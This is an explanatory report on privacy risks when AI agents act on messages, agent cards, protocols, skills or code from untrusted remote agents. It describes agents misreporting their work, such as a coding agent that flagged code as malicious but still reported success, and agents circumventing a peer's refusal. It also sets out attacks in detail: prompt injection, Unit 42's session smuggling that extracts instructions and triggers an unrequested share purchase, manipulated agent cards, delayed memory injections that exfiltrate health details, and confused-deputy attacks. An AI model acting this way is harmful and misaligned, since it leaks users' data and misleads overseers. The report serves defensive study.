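# Privacy risks when AI agents execute protocols or code received from untrusted remote agents

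## What does it mean for an agent to run something another party wrote?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by calling tools, such as a calendar, a mailbox or a payment service. Many agents hold private data about their users and increasingly deal with parties those users do not control. They exchange messages with other companies' agents, read descriptions of services, install packages of instructions and run code. The privacy risk is that this outside material leads the agent to disclose the data, alter it or use it in a way the user never agreed to.

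Suppose a travel assistant works for one user and has access to her passport number, her calendar, her maximum budget for a trip, and information about a health condition that affects which seats and hotels suit her. To book a trip, it has to deal with a booking agent that a stranger runs. Her assistant is the *executing agent*, which holds the private data and acts on what it receives. The booking agent is a *remote agent*, which another party operates and the assistant reaches over a network. A *trust boundary* separates the components she controls from those she does not.

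Some of her data has to cross that boundary. An international booking usually requires her passport number, and the travel dates reveal part of her calendar. The assistant should withhold her budget ceiling, since a seller who knows it has little reason to quote anything lower. Her health condition is harder to classify, because she may want the hotel to know that she needs a step-free room but not why. An assistant that releases nothing would therefore be useless to her, and privacy here means releasing the right items to the right party for the right purpose.

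### How an agent works, and why text can steer it

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a calendar by itself, so a surrounding program gives it tools. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The model receives a goal, breaks it into subtasks and writes a tool call in an agreed format, typically JSON (a common text format for structured data). The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's *context*, which is all the text the model takes in when it produces its next output. The model then reads the result, revises its plan and repeats the cycle.

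The context also holds the agent's working memory, which consists of the conversation so far, the record of tool calls and the model's own notes. Longer-lived memory is stored in files or databases, and the agent fetches pieces of it as needed. The travel assistant's copy of the passport number may stay unused in a database for months, but once the assistant fetches it to fill in a form, the number is in the same context as whatever the booking agent has just sent.

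A developer can give a model a new tool by describing it in the context, so ordinary text can change what an agent does. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models follow instructions in any text that reaches them and cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are. The user's request, the developer's rules and a stranger's reply all reach the model in one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. A developer can put markers around the stranger's reply, but the markers are only more tokens. Ordinary software cannot enforce them as it could enforce a label, which is a mark on a piece of data recording how secret or trustworthy it is.

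In a *prompt injection*, a model follows instructions in text that it was supposed to treat only as data. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a person persuades a model to break its maker's rules. The difference matters for privacy because the victim of an injection is typically the agent's own user, who has done nothing unusual. Willison argues that models can ignore planted instructions but don't do so reliably, because their output varies from run to run and an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways. A warning in the developer's prompt therefore lowers the odds of a successful attack, but nobody can say in advance by how much.

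### From a message to ready-made code

A remote party can supply material of several kinds. The table runs from the least to the most executable.

| Material | In the travel example | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A list of fares, or a question about dates | The assistant's model reads it |
| Tool or agent description | The booking agent's public list of services | The model reads it, often before any business starts |
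| Protocol document | A plain-text format for booking requests | The model reads it and follows it in later messages |
| Routine | Code that the assistant's own model writes from that document | The computer runs it, without calling the model |
| Skill | An installable package for booking with this company | The model follows the instructions; the computer runs any scripts |
| Ready-made code | A program that the booking company wrote | The computer runs it |

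An attacker who sends a message, a description or a protocol document has to get the model to act on it before it has any effect. Ready-made code, once it starts, can do whatever the machine permits without any further action by the model.

A routine differs from the other cases because the user's own model writes it. No outside code enters the system, but the model may have worked from a stranger's specification. The routine then runs without the model. No incoming message can persuade a fixed program that copies a date into a field to do something else, but the program will also keep copying the date even if the request changes into one that a model might have flagged.

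A *skill* is an installable package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent follows to do a task. One published example, skills.sh's *A2A Protocol Reference*, contains reference files on an agent protocol. It also includes an instruction to use version 0.3 by default, and the stated reason is that most implementations support that version. The protocol and its main software kits have since moved to version 1.0, so an agent that follows the package will prefer an older version. Nobody meant any harm here, but a malicious publisher could use a skill to direct an agent in the same way.

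The table is not ordered by danger. A plain message to an agent with full access to a mailbox can harm the user more than a script that runs in an isolated environment with no data in it.

### Two standards: MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises how an agent connects to tools and data. In the MCP documentation, the "host" is the application that contains the model, and "clients" are connectors inside the host that link it to servers. A server can offer data, message templates, and tools for the model to call. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, this involves "arbitrary data access and code execution paths".

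Attackers can exploit tool descriptions. A client asks each server what tools it has and puts the answers into the model's context, so a malicious server can steer the model before anyone has called one of its tools, as the security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in *Jumping the line* (2025). Servers can also attach hints to a tool, for example that it is read-only. The server's own author supplies these hints, and a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post repeats the specification's rule that clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

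The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became stateless in July 2026. Its *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions. A server that needs continuity between calls now issues an explicit reference, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, says this makes servers easier to scale because operators can add or replace copies without synchronizing sessions. The change does not clear the agent's own context, so a hostile tool description that has entered the conversation can remain there even if the server keeps no record of it.

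Agent2Agent (A2A) is closer to the travel assistant's situation, because it standardises how one agent delegates work to another. Google published it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation reports in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) that more than 150 organisations support A2A and that it is in production use in finance, supply chains and mobile phones. A remote agent publishes an *agent card*, a JSON file at a fixed web address that lists what the agent does, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Another agent reads the card and sends a message, which usually opens a *task*, a unit of work with an identifier, a state, a history and eventually some output. Ghumare (2026) stresses in *A2A v1.0* that this design assumes the remote agent is opaque. The travel assistant sees a card, a task identifier and a series of states,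 but not the booking agent's tools, memory or model, so it cannot check what happens to a passport number after sending it.

A2A conversations can also have a memory. Related tasks share a context ID, which Google Cloud's *Task* reference defines as the identifier of a collection of tasks and messages. This context is different from the model's context, though it can feed into it. In the software vendor MuleSoft's implementation, when a caller reuses the ID, the system loads the earlier conversation into each new task. Sander and colleagues classified nine protocols and found this kind of memory, called session state, in every one that connects agents to agents. A task can also pause to ask the client for more input, so the booking agent can ask about dates in one turn and room requirements in another, then combine the answers.

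The agent card also goes into the client model's context, and Ghumare advises developers to treat it as untrusted input. He cites a Palo Alto Networks write-up of cards whose descriptions carry injected instructions. Version 1.0 specifies how to sign a card cryptographically. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key holder signed it, but the client still has to decide whether that key holder should receive anyone's passport number.

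The protocols also do little to establish what a request means. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, surveyed 18 of them and found increasingly mature support for delivering and parsing messages, but little for clarifying or verifying intent. Their example is a request to book a flight to Springfield, which can arrive intact and correctly formatted before anyone has established which Springfield is meant. Similarly, a request for a health record can be correctly formatted even if it isn't justified.

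### Agora: from a document to a program

MCP and A2A fix the main message formats in advance. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposed Agora, which lets agents agree on new formats as they go. The idea that an agent might turn a shared description of a protocol into working code by itself comes from Agora.

Natural language can express almost any request, but each message requires a call to a model. Conventional interfaces are cheap to run, but a programmer has to build each one. To reduce costs, Marro and colleagues proposed using natural language for rare exchanges and code for frequent ones, with the models writing much of the code. A *protocol document* links the natural language to the code. It describes in plain text how two agents are to exchange messages, in enough detail for an agent to implement. Its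 identifier is a *hash*, a short string that a program computes from the text and that changes if the text changes.

With two agents named Alice and Bob, an exchange runs as follows:

1. Alice sends Bob a query made up of the document's hash, a list of addresses from which Bob can download the document, and a body in the format that the document lays down.
2. If Bob does not have the document, Bob downloads it, checks that it matches the hash and stores it. Bob may also reject the protocol.
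3. Bob looks for a *routine*, code that handles messages under this protocol without calling the model. If Bob has one, it produces the answer.
4. If there is no routine, Bob's model works out the answer.
5. When repeated queries under the same protocol make those model calls expensive, Bob's model writes a routine, and later queries go straight to it.

If a routine fails, the two agents go back to natural language. Alice can write a routine for her side too, independently of Bob.

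Marro and colleagues first tried this with an agent that manages guided tours in London and one that supplies weather forecasts. The two agents negotiated a format in which the query contains a date and a place, and the reply contains a temperature, an amount of rain and one of four weather conditions. Negotiating the protocol and writing the routines cost $0.043, while one exchange in natural language cost $0.020 on average, so the protocol paid for itself by the third exchange. A larger trial with 100 agents and 1,000 queries cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with natural language alone.

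The savings explain why an agent's owner would want this. In the large network from the same trials, one of three shared databases passed its protocol documents to its neighbours after every ten queries, so an agent could adopt a format that two others had negotiated. Marro and colleagues stress that the weather exchange, from negotiation to routine, happened without human intervention. This matters for privacy because nobody had to read the document or the code before the agents used them.

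One of their use cases is a personal assistant that arranges a flight, a car and a hotel in Paris. The agents start in natural language, then propose a routine for the next time. In the running example, the travel assistant's model would handle the first booking by reading each question and choosing what to answer. Some bookings later, a routine might fill in the form, including the passport number, because the document lists a field for it. If the document also lists fields for medical needs and maximum price, a routine that follows it will fill those in too, provided it can reach the data.

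The hash does not protect against this. It confirms that both agents mean the same document, but not that the document is safe to follow. A format that requires too much information still passes the check.

In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) compared MCP, A2A, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), a peer-to-peer system with cryptographic identities and a layer in which agents negotiate how to communicate. They report that published security analyses of Agora and ANP remain limited. They also report that Agora's design assumes cooperative agents and has no explicit threat model, meaning no account of who might attack and how.

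Their own assessment covers twelve weaknesses across the set-up, operation and updating of each protocol. They graded likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two. For normal operation, they rated MCP and Agora high risk overall and A2A moderate. They placed ANP in between, since its authentication is strong but a successful attack could do wide damage. They also rated Agora high risk for updating, because outdated or fake documents can spread through the network. These grades are expert judgements based on specifications and design documents, and the paper's only experiment concerns MCP. Some details are also out of date, since A2A now has a standard way to sign agent cards, which they counted as unsigned.

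Agora partly protects the integrity of its documents, despite the complaint that it does not. The receiver checks the hash, so as long as the hash function is sound, nobody can replace the text behind a hash that both sides already use undetected. But Agora has no signature that ties a document to an author, so an agent that receives a new document with a new hash has no built-in way to tell a genuine update from a stranger's substitute.

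Sander and colleagues classify Agora as implemented but not ready for production, so few users are likely to be exposed to it today. But any agent that reads a service's documentation and writes a script to use that service also turns another party's text into code that runs alongside its user's data.

### Three conditions for exposure

Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. Reading or running a stranger's material meets only the second, so it does not by itself expose anything. The third is easy to meet by accident. A tool that can make a web request can carry data out, even if the request only loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks.

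*Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) applies the same conditions to agent privacy and describes a case involving the database service Supabase. A coding agent had highly privileged access to a database through MCP. A malicious user got the agent to read private data and write it back into a support ticket, which served as the outward channel. Researchers have paid little attention to such risks. Of the 1,322 AI privacy papers from 2016 to 2025 that Mireshghallah and Li examined, 2.0% dealt with agents, while 48.4% dealt with models that leak their training data.

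The three conditions describe theft, but private data can be deleted or exposed without all three. An injected instruction that makes the travel assistant delete a calendar entry needs a tool that can write to the calendar, but no way to send anything out. Private data can also leak without an attacker, since the assistant might mention the health condition when answering an innocent question about seating.

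Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether, and he notes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by closing the outward channel. Neither remedy suits the travel assistant well, because booking the trip involves all three conditions from the first exchange of passenger details. The booking agent's messages are untrusted content, the assistant's replies are an outward channel, and the booking requires some private data. The assistant's designer can still control how much of the user's data the model can reach while it reads untrusted text, and what its replies may contain.

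## How can a remote agent's messages expose or alter private data?

Even if the booking agent sends only text and no code, its messages can lead the travel assistant to *read* private data the booking doesn't require, *change* data the assistant has stored, or *transmit* data to someone who shouldn't have it. Attacks often combine these operations, but the operations depend on different permissions, so a designer can sometimes remove one permission and leave the others.

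### Reading

Suppose the booking agent asks whether anything restricts the user's travel dates. The assistant searches her calendar and finds a hospital appointment, which is now in the model's context. Nothing has left her system yet, but the model may use the appointment in anything it writes later.

Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*, describe a similar case without an attacker. An assistant booking a holiday reads the user's full calendar, including medical appointments, when it only needs to know which days are free. They recommend a narrower permission that covers only availability. This permission would also prevent a hostile message from getting the assistant to look up the medical appointments.

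A misleading message can also make a model look up more than it otherwise would. Mahapatra (2026), in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, gave four models a message in which a remote agent claimed that a change already had approval and should go ahead at once. In a control version, approval was still pending. The models could call a tool or stop. None tried to make the change in any of the 319 usable trials. But Claude Sonnet 5 stopped in only 25% of the trials with the claimed approval, compared with 95% of the control trials. When it didn't stop, it ran a read-only diagnostic tool.

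Mahapatra treats that shift as exploratory and warns against interpreting the lack of attempted changes as resistance, since the task may have given the models too little reason to attempt any. Read-only calls can still put privacy at risk because they bring private data into the context.

### Changing

The assistant can also alter private data when it saves notes to its memory, edits the calendar or updates the user's profile. A message from the booking agent might lead it to record, falsely, that the user always accepts flexible fares. A filter on outgoing messages would not catch this, and the damage may only show weeks later, when the assistant relies on the note.

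An attacker may also be able to interfere with the remote side's records. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn the A2A specification into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions, then looked for attacks open to a participant who obeys every rule and turns on every optional safeguard. In A2A, a context ID groups related tasks into one conversation. The paper found that the specification ties each task to the client that created it but assigns no owner to the conversation. Another authenticated client that knows the ID can therefore start a new task in the same conversation, and the server's answer will draw on what the first client said.

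If the booking company serves many customers, a second customer's agent could receive answers based partly on this user's dates and room requirements. The same flaw would let that agent corrupt data, because whatever it adds to the conversation would affect how the company handles this user's next request.

The attacker must know a valid ID, and a company can check ownership even though the specification does not require it. Lotfi and colleagues confirmed the flaw in a machine-checked model but have not yet reproduced it in running agents. They reported it to the A2A maintainers and are working with them on a fix. Human reviewers confirmed 11 of the 16 candidate vulnerabilities their method found, rejected four as false alarms and identified one as a duplicate.

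### Transmitting

Data can leave in a reply, in the argument of a tool call, or in a field that the protocol asks for. Tool arguments are easier to overlook than replies. If the assistant searches the web for hotels near a dialysis clinic, the search provider learns something about the user's health even if the booking agent never does. Such leaks can also be deliberate. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a known attack on MCP in which an attacker manipulates a tool's parameters so that requests to an outside server include the conversation history. The assistant can also disclose data through normal behavior, by filling in a protocol field such as the one for medical needs in the Agora example.

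Mahapatra's main experiment tested how a label on a record affects what an agent sends. The agent read a customer record through MCP and then either wrote to a remote agent over A2A or stopped. Each of the ten invented records had three versions: one with a confidential header, one with no header and one with a header saying the record was public and fine to share. The private values, such as names, phone numbers and account numbers, were identical in all three. The agent's standing rules forbade it to send sensitive content without explicit authorisation. The table shows how many of 40 trials produced a message that copied at least one private value word for word.

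| Model | Confidential header | No header | Public header |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The header mostly affected whether Claude Sonnet 5 wrote to the remote agent, and whenever the model did write, it copied private values. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in nearly every trial but copied values only under the public header. For both models, one line of text worked as permission, and the software did not check whether it was true. Anyone who can edit the record could presumably add that line.

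These counts exclude paraphrases, so data may have leaked even when the count is zero. They also don't show whether a confidential header protects data, because the models rarely copied values even from unlabelled records.

### The confused deputy

In all of these cases, the assistant has permission to do what it does. The calendar service accepts the request because it is valid and comes from a program that the user authorised. Computer scientists call such a program a *confused deputy*, a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. It uses permissions it holds for one party to serve another party's purpose, without distinguishing between the two. Language models are prone to this because, as the previous section explained, they receive the user's request and the remote agent's message through the same channel.

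Ordinary access control misses this problem because it checks whether the assistant may read the calendar, but not who prompted it to do so. MCP can also hide which agent made a request. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), the MCP server holds the credentials for the databases and services behind it, and those systems authorise each request by the server's identity alone, with no information about which agent made it or why. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, cites work by Kim and colleagues in which an outside agent induced an internal MCP tool to perform sensitive operations without violating the protocol or gaining any privileges.

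Giving the assistant fewer permissions, or making its permissions depend on what prompted the request, helps more than stronger passwords or better authentication. Those do little here because the assistant really is the user's assistant.

### A conversation that goes wrong gradually

In late 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated a multi-turn attack by a malicious research assistant on a financial assistant that could access a user's investment portfolio and buy shares. The financial assistant had delegated news research to the malicious agent over A2A. Unit 42 calls the technique *agent session smuggling* because the remote agent inserts extra instructions into the session between the original request and the expected answer.

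In the first demonstration, the user looked at her portfolio and then asked for a briefing on the AI market. The financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant, which asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions before answering. The financial assistant's replies gradually revealed its system instructions, its list of tools and their format, and the user's earlier conversation. The log contains 17 entries from this exchange between the request and the final answer. The research assistant then delivered the briefing as normal.

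In the second demonstration, which used the same set-up, the research assistant presented extra steps as part of processing the request, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the victim had, either from public information or from the first attack.

The researchers could see the intermediate messages only because they used a developer interface that displays every internal step. A normal chat window would probably have shown the user only the news summary.

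Any protocol that remembers earlier turns would allow this attack, and Unit 42 stresses that it is not a flaw in A2A itself. The attacker can adapt each question to the last answer, whereas a malicious document gets only one try. The demonstrations show that the attack can work, but Unit 42 gives no success rate and had not seen it used outside its own tests. The write-up also recommends AI security products sold by Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company.

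One proposed defence is *context grounding*, in which the client agent records what the user originally wanted, compares each incoming message with it, and ends the session if the conversation drifts. This might have caught the share purchase, which has little to do with a news briefing. It would help the travel assistant less, because a question about medical needs is on topic for a hotel booking whether the hotel wants to prepare a room or sell the answer.

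### Agent cards act before the first message

A hostile agent can influence the assistant even earlier, through its agent card. When the assistant compares candidates for booking the trip, its model reads all their cards before choosing one, so even an agent that the assistant never contacts can influence the model.

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) sorts card manipulations into ten types. Some are prompt injections. Others exaggerate an agent's accuracy, claim skills it doesn't have, or list skills that seem harmless individually but are dangerous in combination. Some hide the manipulation from automated checks, for example with lookalike characters or a very long description. For privacy, the main danger is that the assistant picks the wrong agent and sends it the passport number.

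To see how common this is, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains for cards at the standard address and found 310 valid ones. Two people labelled each card independently, agreed on 96.8% of them and settled the rest by discussion. They judged 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. One card, for an agent that analyses cryptocurrencies, had a line in the middle of its marketing copy saying that the agent "should be the top recommendation". The card contains no obvious command and looks much like ordinary advertising.

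There is little sign of widespread abuse so far, but there are also few public cards to abuse. The probe would have missed cards that companies share privately. The labels cover only the text of each card, so an agent with a benign card may still misuse the data it receives.

The same researchers built SecCard, a system that checks a card before it reaches the assistant's model. SecCard first verifies the card's format, then applies fixed rules for signs such as suspicious characters and unusual web addresses, and uses a separate language model to evaluate the text. That model has no tools or memory, so an injection that fools it can't directly cause any further action.

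They tested nine models as judges. In the first test, they took 60 benign cards from the internet and made ten manipulated copies of each. The best judge, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of the manipulated cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals (1.7%). In a second test with 260 fully synthetic bad cards, the share caught ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo, a small open model, to 92.3% for GPT-5.5.

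Results on the real cards were more mixed. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its alarms were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged nearly half of the benign cards, which would make it hard to use without a person to check its decisions. The tests did not include adaptive attackers, who keep rewriting a card until the judge accepts it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave these to future work, and recall against them could be considerably lower.

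### What a signature on a card is worth

Unit 42 recommends that agents demand signed cards before they start a session. A signature makes it harder to impersonate a known company, but a company can still sign false statements. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the skills on a card are the publisher's own claims, which the protocol offers no way to verify. An agent that fully complies with the protocol can advertise a skill it lacks, collect the confidential data that comes with the task, and return an invented result without triggering any error.

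The client also needs to get the verification key from a source it already trusts. If it accepts a key from an address supplied by the card, a stranger can produce a card that passes the check. If an attacker breaks into an honest company's systems, the attacker can exploit the trust clients placed in that company.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that independent parties attest to individual skills, and that clients require this attestation before delegating a sensitive task. The assistant could then rely on someone other than the seller. They acknowledge that this still would not cover what the agent does once it has the data. For the travel assistant, a signature is mostly useful for confirming that it has reached an airline the user already has in mind, and much less useful for choosing among unfamiliar ones.

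### Attack tests on a travel system

In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks on a complete system of agents. They adapted the A2A project's official sample application to travel, healthcare and finance. In this application, a host agent serves the user and delegates work to three remote agents. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Two of the attacks tie up the system with stalled or circular tasks. They threaten availability rather than privacy. The remaining four bear on private data:

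- In *card spoofing*, the attacker publishes near-copies of a legitimate agent's card to divert its tasks.
- In *capability cloaking*, an agent with an innocent card has hidden functions.
- In *agent-side request forgery*, the attacker sends a link to an internal resource, and the victim agent opens it with its own privileges and returns the contents.
- In *artifact-triggered script injection*, a remote agent returns a document with a script hidden in it, which may then run in the user's browser.

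The last two are confused-deputy attacks in which the host agent forwards hostile material to its target.

Every attack except card spoofing succeeded in 100% of trials in all three domains. Card spoofing succeeded in 82% of the travel trials, averaged over several models, but the model had to find one genuine card among ten fakes, and a random pick would have been wrong about 91% of the time. Script injection counted as a success once the document with a planted test string reached the client, whether or not a script then ran or stole anything. Cloaking counted as a success if the system failed to notice the hidden functions. The tests show that the sample application has hardly any defences of its own, but they are weaker evidence about commercial products that have some.

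Li and colleagues then added NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA product that screens a model's inputs and outputs. In the travel system, the success rate of request forgery fell from 100% to 37%, probably because internal addresses are easy to recognise. Script injection still succeeded 94% of the time. They recommend instructing the host agent to reject links to internal addresses and to strip active content from documents. Enforcing both rules with a conventional program seems safer, because it wouldn't rely on the model's judgement.

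### Text that takes effect in a later session

An assistant with long-term memory can also store a stranger's instruction and follow it much later. In *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues measured this with a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends one email that puts an instruction in the assistant's memory when the assistant reads it. The instruction has no effect until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as her health, taxes or legal affairs. The assistant then emails the attacker what she said.

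Das and colleagues tested the attack on four memory designs, ranging from a simple list of facts to a searchable archive of past conversations. With no defence and 100 harmless sessions between the email and the trigger, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials against Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the design, and in 15% to 85% against GPT-5-mini. An ordinary attacker would probably do worse, because an automated search had refined each email over as many as 40 rounds with full access to the assistant's instructions and memory design. Still, emails refined against GPT-5-mini worked unchanged on the larger GPT-5 in 70% of trials with the searchable archive, though they never worked with one of the other designs.

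This attack requires a lasting memory, a source of untrusted text and a way to send messages, and the travel assistant has all three. Ending the session with a suspicious booking agent would not remove what the assistant had already stored. Months later, the user might discuss a new diagnosis while planning a different trip with a different company, and have no reason to connect that conversation to the earlier session.

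Das and colleagues tested four defences. The table gives their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the searchable archive. Utility here is the average success rate across seven kinds of legitimate task.

| Defence | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% |
| Store only what the user wrote | 5% | 89% |
| Store nothing after reading untrusted content | 5% | 71% |
| Cut each stored entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% |
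| Block sending once untrusted content is present | 0% | 71% |

The averages do not show which tasks stop working. The first defence in the table makes the assistant forget its own suggestions, so it could not recall an itinerary it proposed last week. The rule that blocks sending has a mathematical proof that the stored instruction cannot get data out, provided the system tracks every piece of untrusted content. But the rule also stops the assistant from answering an email it has just read. It would end every negotiation by the travel assistant after the booking agent's first message.

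Storing only the user's own words looks like the best fit for her. A booking agent's text would then never enter long-term memory, and she would lose some convenience but could still book trips. But Das and colleagues did not consider this defence sound for every design. If the model decides what to save, an injected instruction could tell it to save something else.

### Asking the user first

A person can also be asked to approve sensitive steps. Unit 42 considers this the most effective defence against session smuggling, provided the model can't influence the approval request. The surrounding program should pause the task and show a fixed prompt in a separate part of the interface, or send a notification to the user's phone. If the model wrote the prompt, an attacker who controlled the model could describe a share purchase as a routine update.

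Louck and colleagues propose building user approval into A2A itself. A task can already pause when an agent needs more input, but that input may come from another program. They would add a separate state in which the task waits until the user agrees. In their version of the holiday booking, the assistant first asks whether it may share the dates she is free. Later it asks her to approve $1,000 for the hotel, $500 for the flight and $50 for the taxi. It also obtains a payment token from her bank, which is valid for five minutes and only for those purchases.

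The three payments share one approval to limit what Louck and colleagues call consent fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start to approve them without reading. They argue this by analogy with login confirmations and did not measure it for agents, but it's plausible. A single trip can involve dozens of messages, and an agent would save the user little effort if she had to approve each one. But when approvals are grouped, one careless click covers several transactions.

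Even an attentive user may give her credentials to an agent she doesn't know, because she can judge only what the prompt shows her. Lotfi and colleagues describe a chain of agents in which one far down the line asks for credentials. A2A passes the request back up without recording which agent made it, so the request seems to come from the user's own assistant. A useful prompt would need to name the final recipient and show the exact data, but the protocol does not currently carry enough information to identify the recipient.

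Approval also works better for payments than for lookups. A payment happens once or twice per trip and has a clear amount and payee. Lookups happen constantly, and the user can hardly tell in advance which ones will matter. Narrow permissions, such as access to free days instead of the full calendar, protect her during lookups without asking her anything.

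## What more is at risk when the agent runs code it was given?

Narrow permissions protect the user only while the assistant reaches her calendar through a tool that enforces them. If the assistant runs a script from the booking company on her computer, the script can bypass that tool. It can open the file where the calendar program keeps its data, or find the stored login and download the whole calendar.

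The script can do this because it has *ambient authority*, meaning permissions that a program has merely because of who started it. An operating system usually decides what a program may access by checking whose account it runs under. The assistant runs under the user's account, and so does anything the assistant starts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* that an installed skill therefore gets all of the agent's privileges, and nobody authorises its access to each password separately. It can use the network and read configuration files and *environment variables*, the named values a program receives when it starts. Developers often use these variables to store API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to online services.

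Running code from a remote agent exposes much more than exchanging messages with it does. When the booking agent only sends messages, a private item has to enter the model's context before the model can leak it. A program can take the passport number directly from the database and then search the rest of the disk, including documents that have nothing to do with travel. It can also change those files and send data out over its own connection, bypassing any filter on the assistant's replies. The harm can continue long after the user deletes the script, because someone with stolen credentials, such as the calendar login, can still read next year's appointments from another computer.

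The model can still refuse to run the program, or find a problem by reading the code first. Once the program starts, the model typically receives only what the program prints. The same is true of a routine, even though the assistant's own model wrote it. Running code in isolation can limit what it accesses, but Chen and colleagues note that many skill frameworks run directly in the user's environment.

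### Flaws in the agent's own software

An attacker doesn't always need to supply a program, because the assistant is already a program with ambient authority, and a bug in it can turn ordinary input into an action on the user's computer.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, looked for such bugs in OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines. OpenClaw can run commands, control a browser, send messages and use stored passwords. They audited OpenClaw's *runtime*, the conventional code around the model. This code assembles the prompt, interprets the model's output, starts tools, loads skills and checks permissions.

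Zhang and colleagues found three main trust boundaries in the runtime: where the user's input enters, where the agent hands work to tools and skills, and where it contacts outside services. Every part of the runtime has the agent's full privileges, so no internal barrier contains a fault in one part. They argue that an agent can therefore be unsafe even if its model behaves well and its skills are harmless. For example, a permission check is useless if the runtime has already run the skill's set-up code.

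OpenClaw's record suggests that such faults are common. The project published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and Zhang and colleagues recovered the vulnerable source code for 446 of them. About a third of those 446 were rated high or critical in severity. The largest group, with 77 advisories, concerned actions that the software allowed without properly checking who requested them. Another 31 concerned file paths that led the program outside the folder it was supposed to stay in, and 30 concerned data that ended up as part of a system command. With a file-path flaw, the travel assistant might overwrite an unrelated file when saving a booking confirmation, even though its model had made no mistake.

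People found and reported these flaws in one heavily examined project, so the total doesn't show how many remain or how other agents compare. Automated tools can help find more, but only to a degree. Two widely used code scanners flagged the right file for 22% and 14% of the 217 most recent advisories. With rules that Zhang and colleagues wrote specifically for agents, the figures rose to 67% and 75%. This measure is generous because any warning counted as a success if it was in a file that the eventual fix changed. When the researchers ran the improved scanners on OpenClaw's current code and checked 50 of the warnings by hand, only six were real.

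### Harmful code in a team of agents

Dividing the work among several agents does not guarantee safety, even though each of them can refuse a harmful step. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, found that a team can run harmful code even when its members tend to refuse.

They tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building such teams. In most set-ups, a coordinating agent, the *orchestrator*, assigned each step to a specialist that could browse the web, read files, or write or run code. All the agents worked for the user and none was malicious. The attacker controlled only a web page or file that the user asked the team to read. The planted content imitated the status information that agents pass to one another, so the team treated running the attacker's code as part of the user's task.

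The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, running each combination of framework, model, input and wording ten times. They replaced the step that would have executed the code with one that recorded the attempt.

A malicious web page got the team of agents to run the code in 45% to 64% of trials, averaged across models, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. The true figures may be higher, because the paper seems to have swapped the averages for web pages and local files in the three AutoGen set-ups. Its model-by-model results for web pages in those set-ups average 67% to 77%. Results also varied greatly between models. MetaGPT ran the code in 90% of web trials with GPT-4o and in 2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

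A smaller test on CrewAI bears more directly on privacy. The planted content was designed to make the agents collect the user's personal details from their data sources and send them out. Depending on the models, this succeeded in 3% to 27% of trials with a web page and 23% to 65% with a local file. Triedman and colleagues point out that this kind of theft can work even when the agents run in an isolated container, because the container also holds the user data they need to do their job.

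A developer who tested each agent separately could easily have missed the problem. When the user asked directly for malicious code, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran any. Three older styles of prompt injection succeeded in at most 1% of trials. But each agent judged only its own step and trusted what the others reported, which made the team a confused deputy. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but then reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote some and a third agent executed it.

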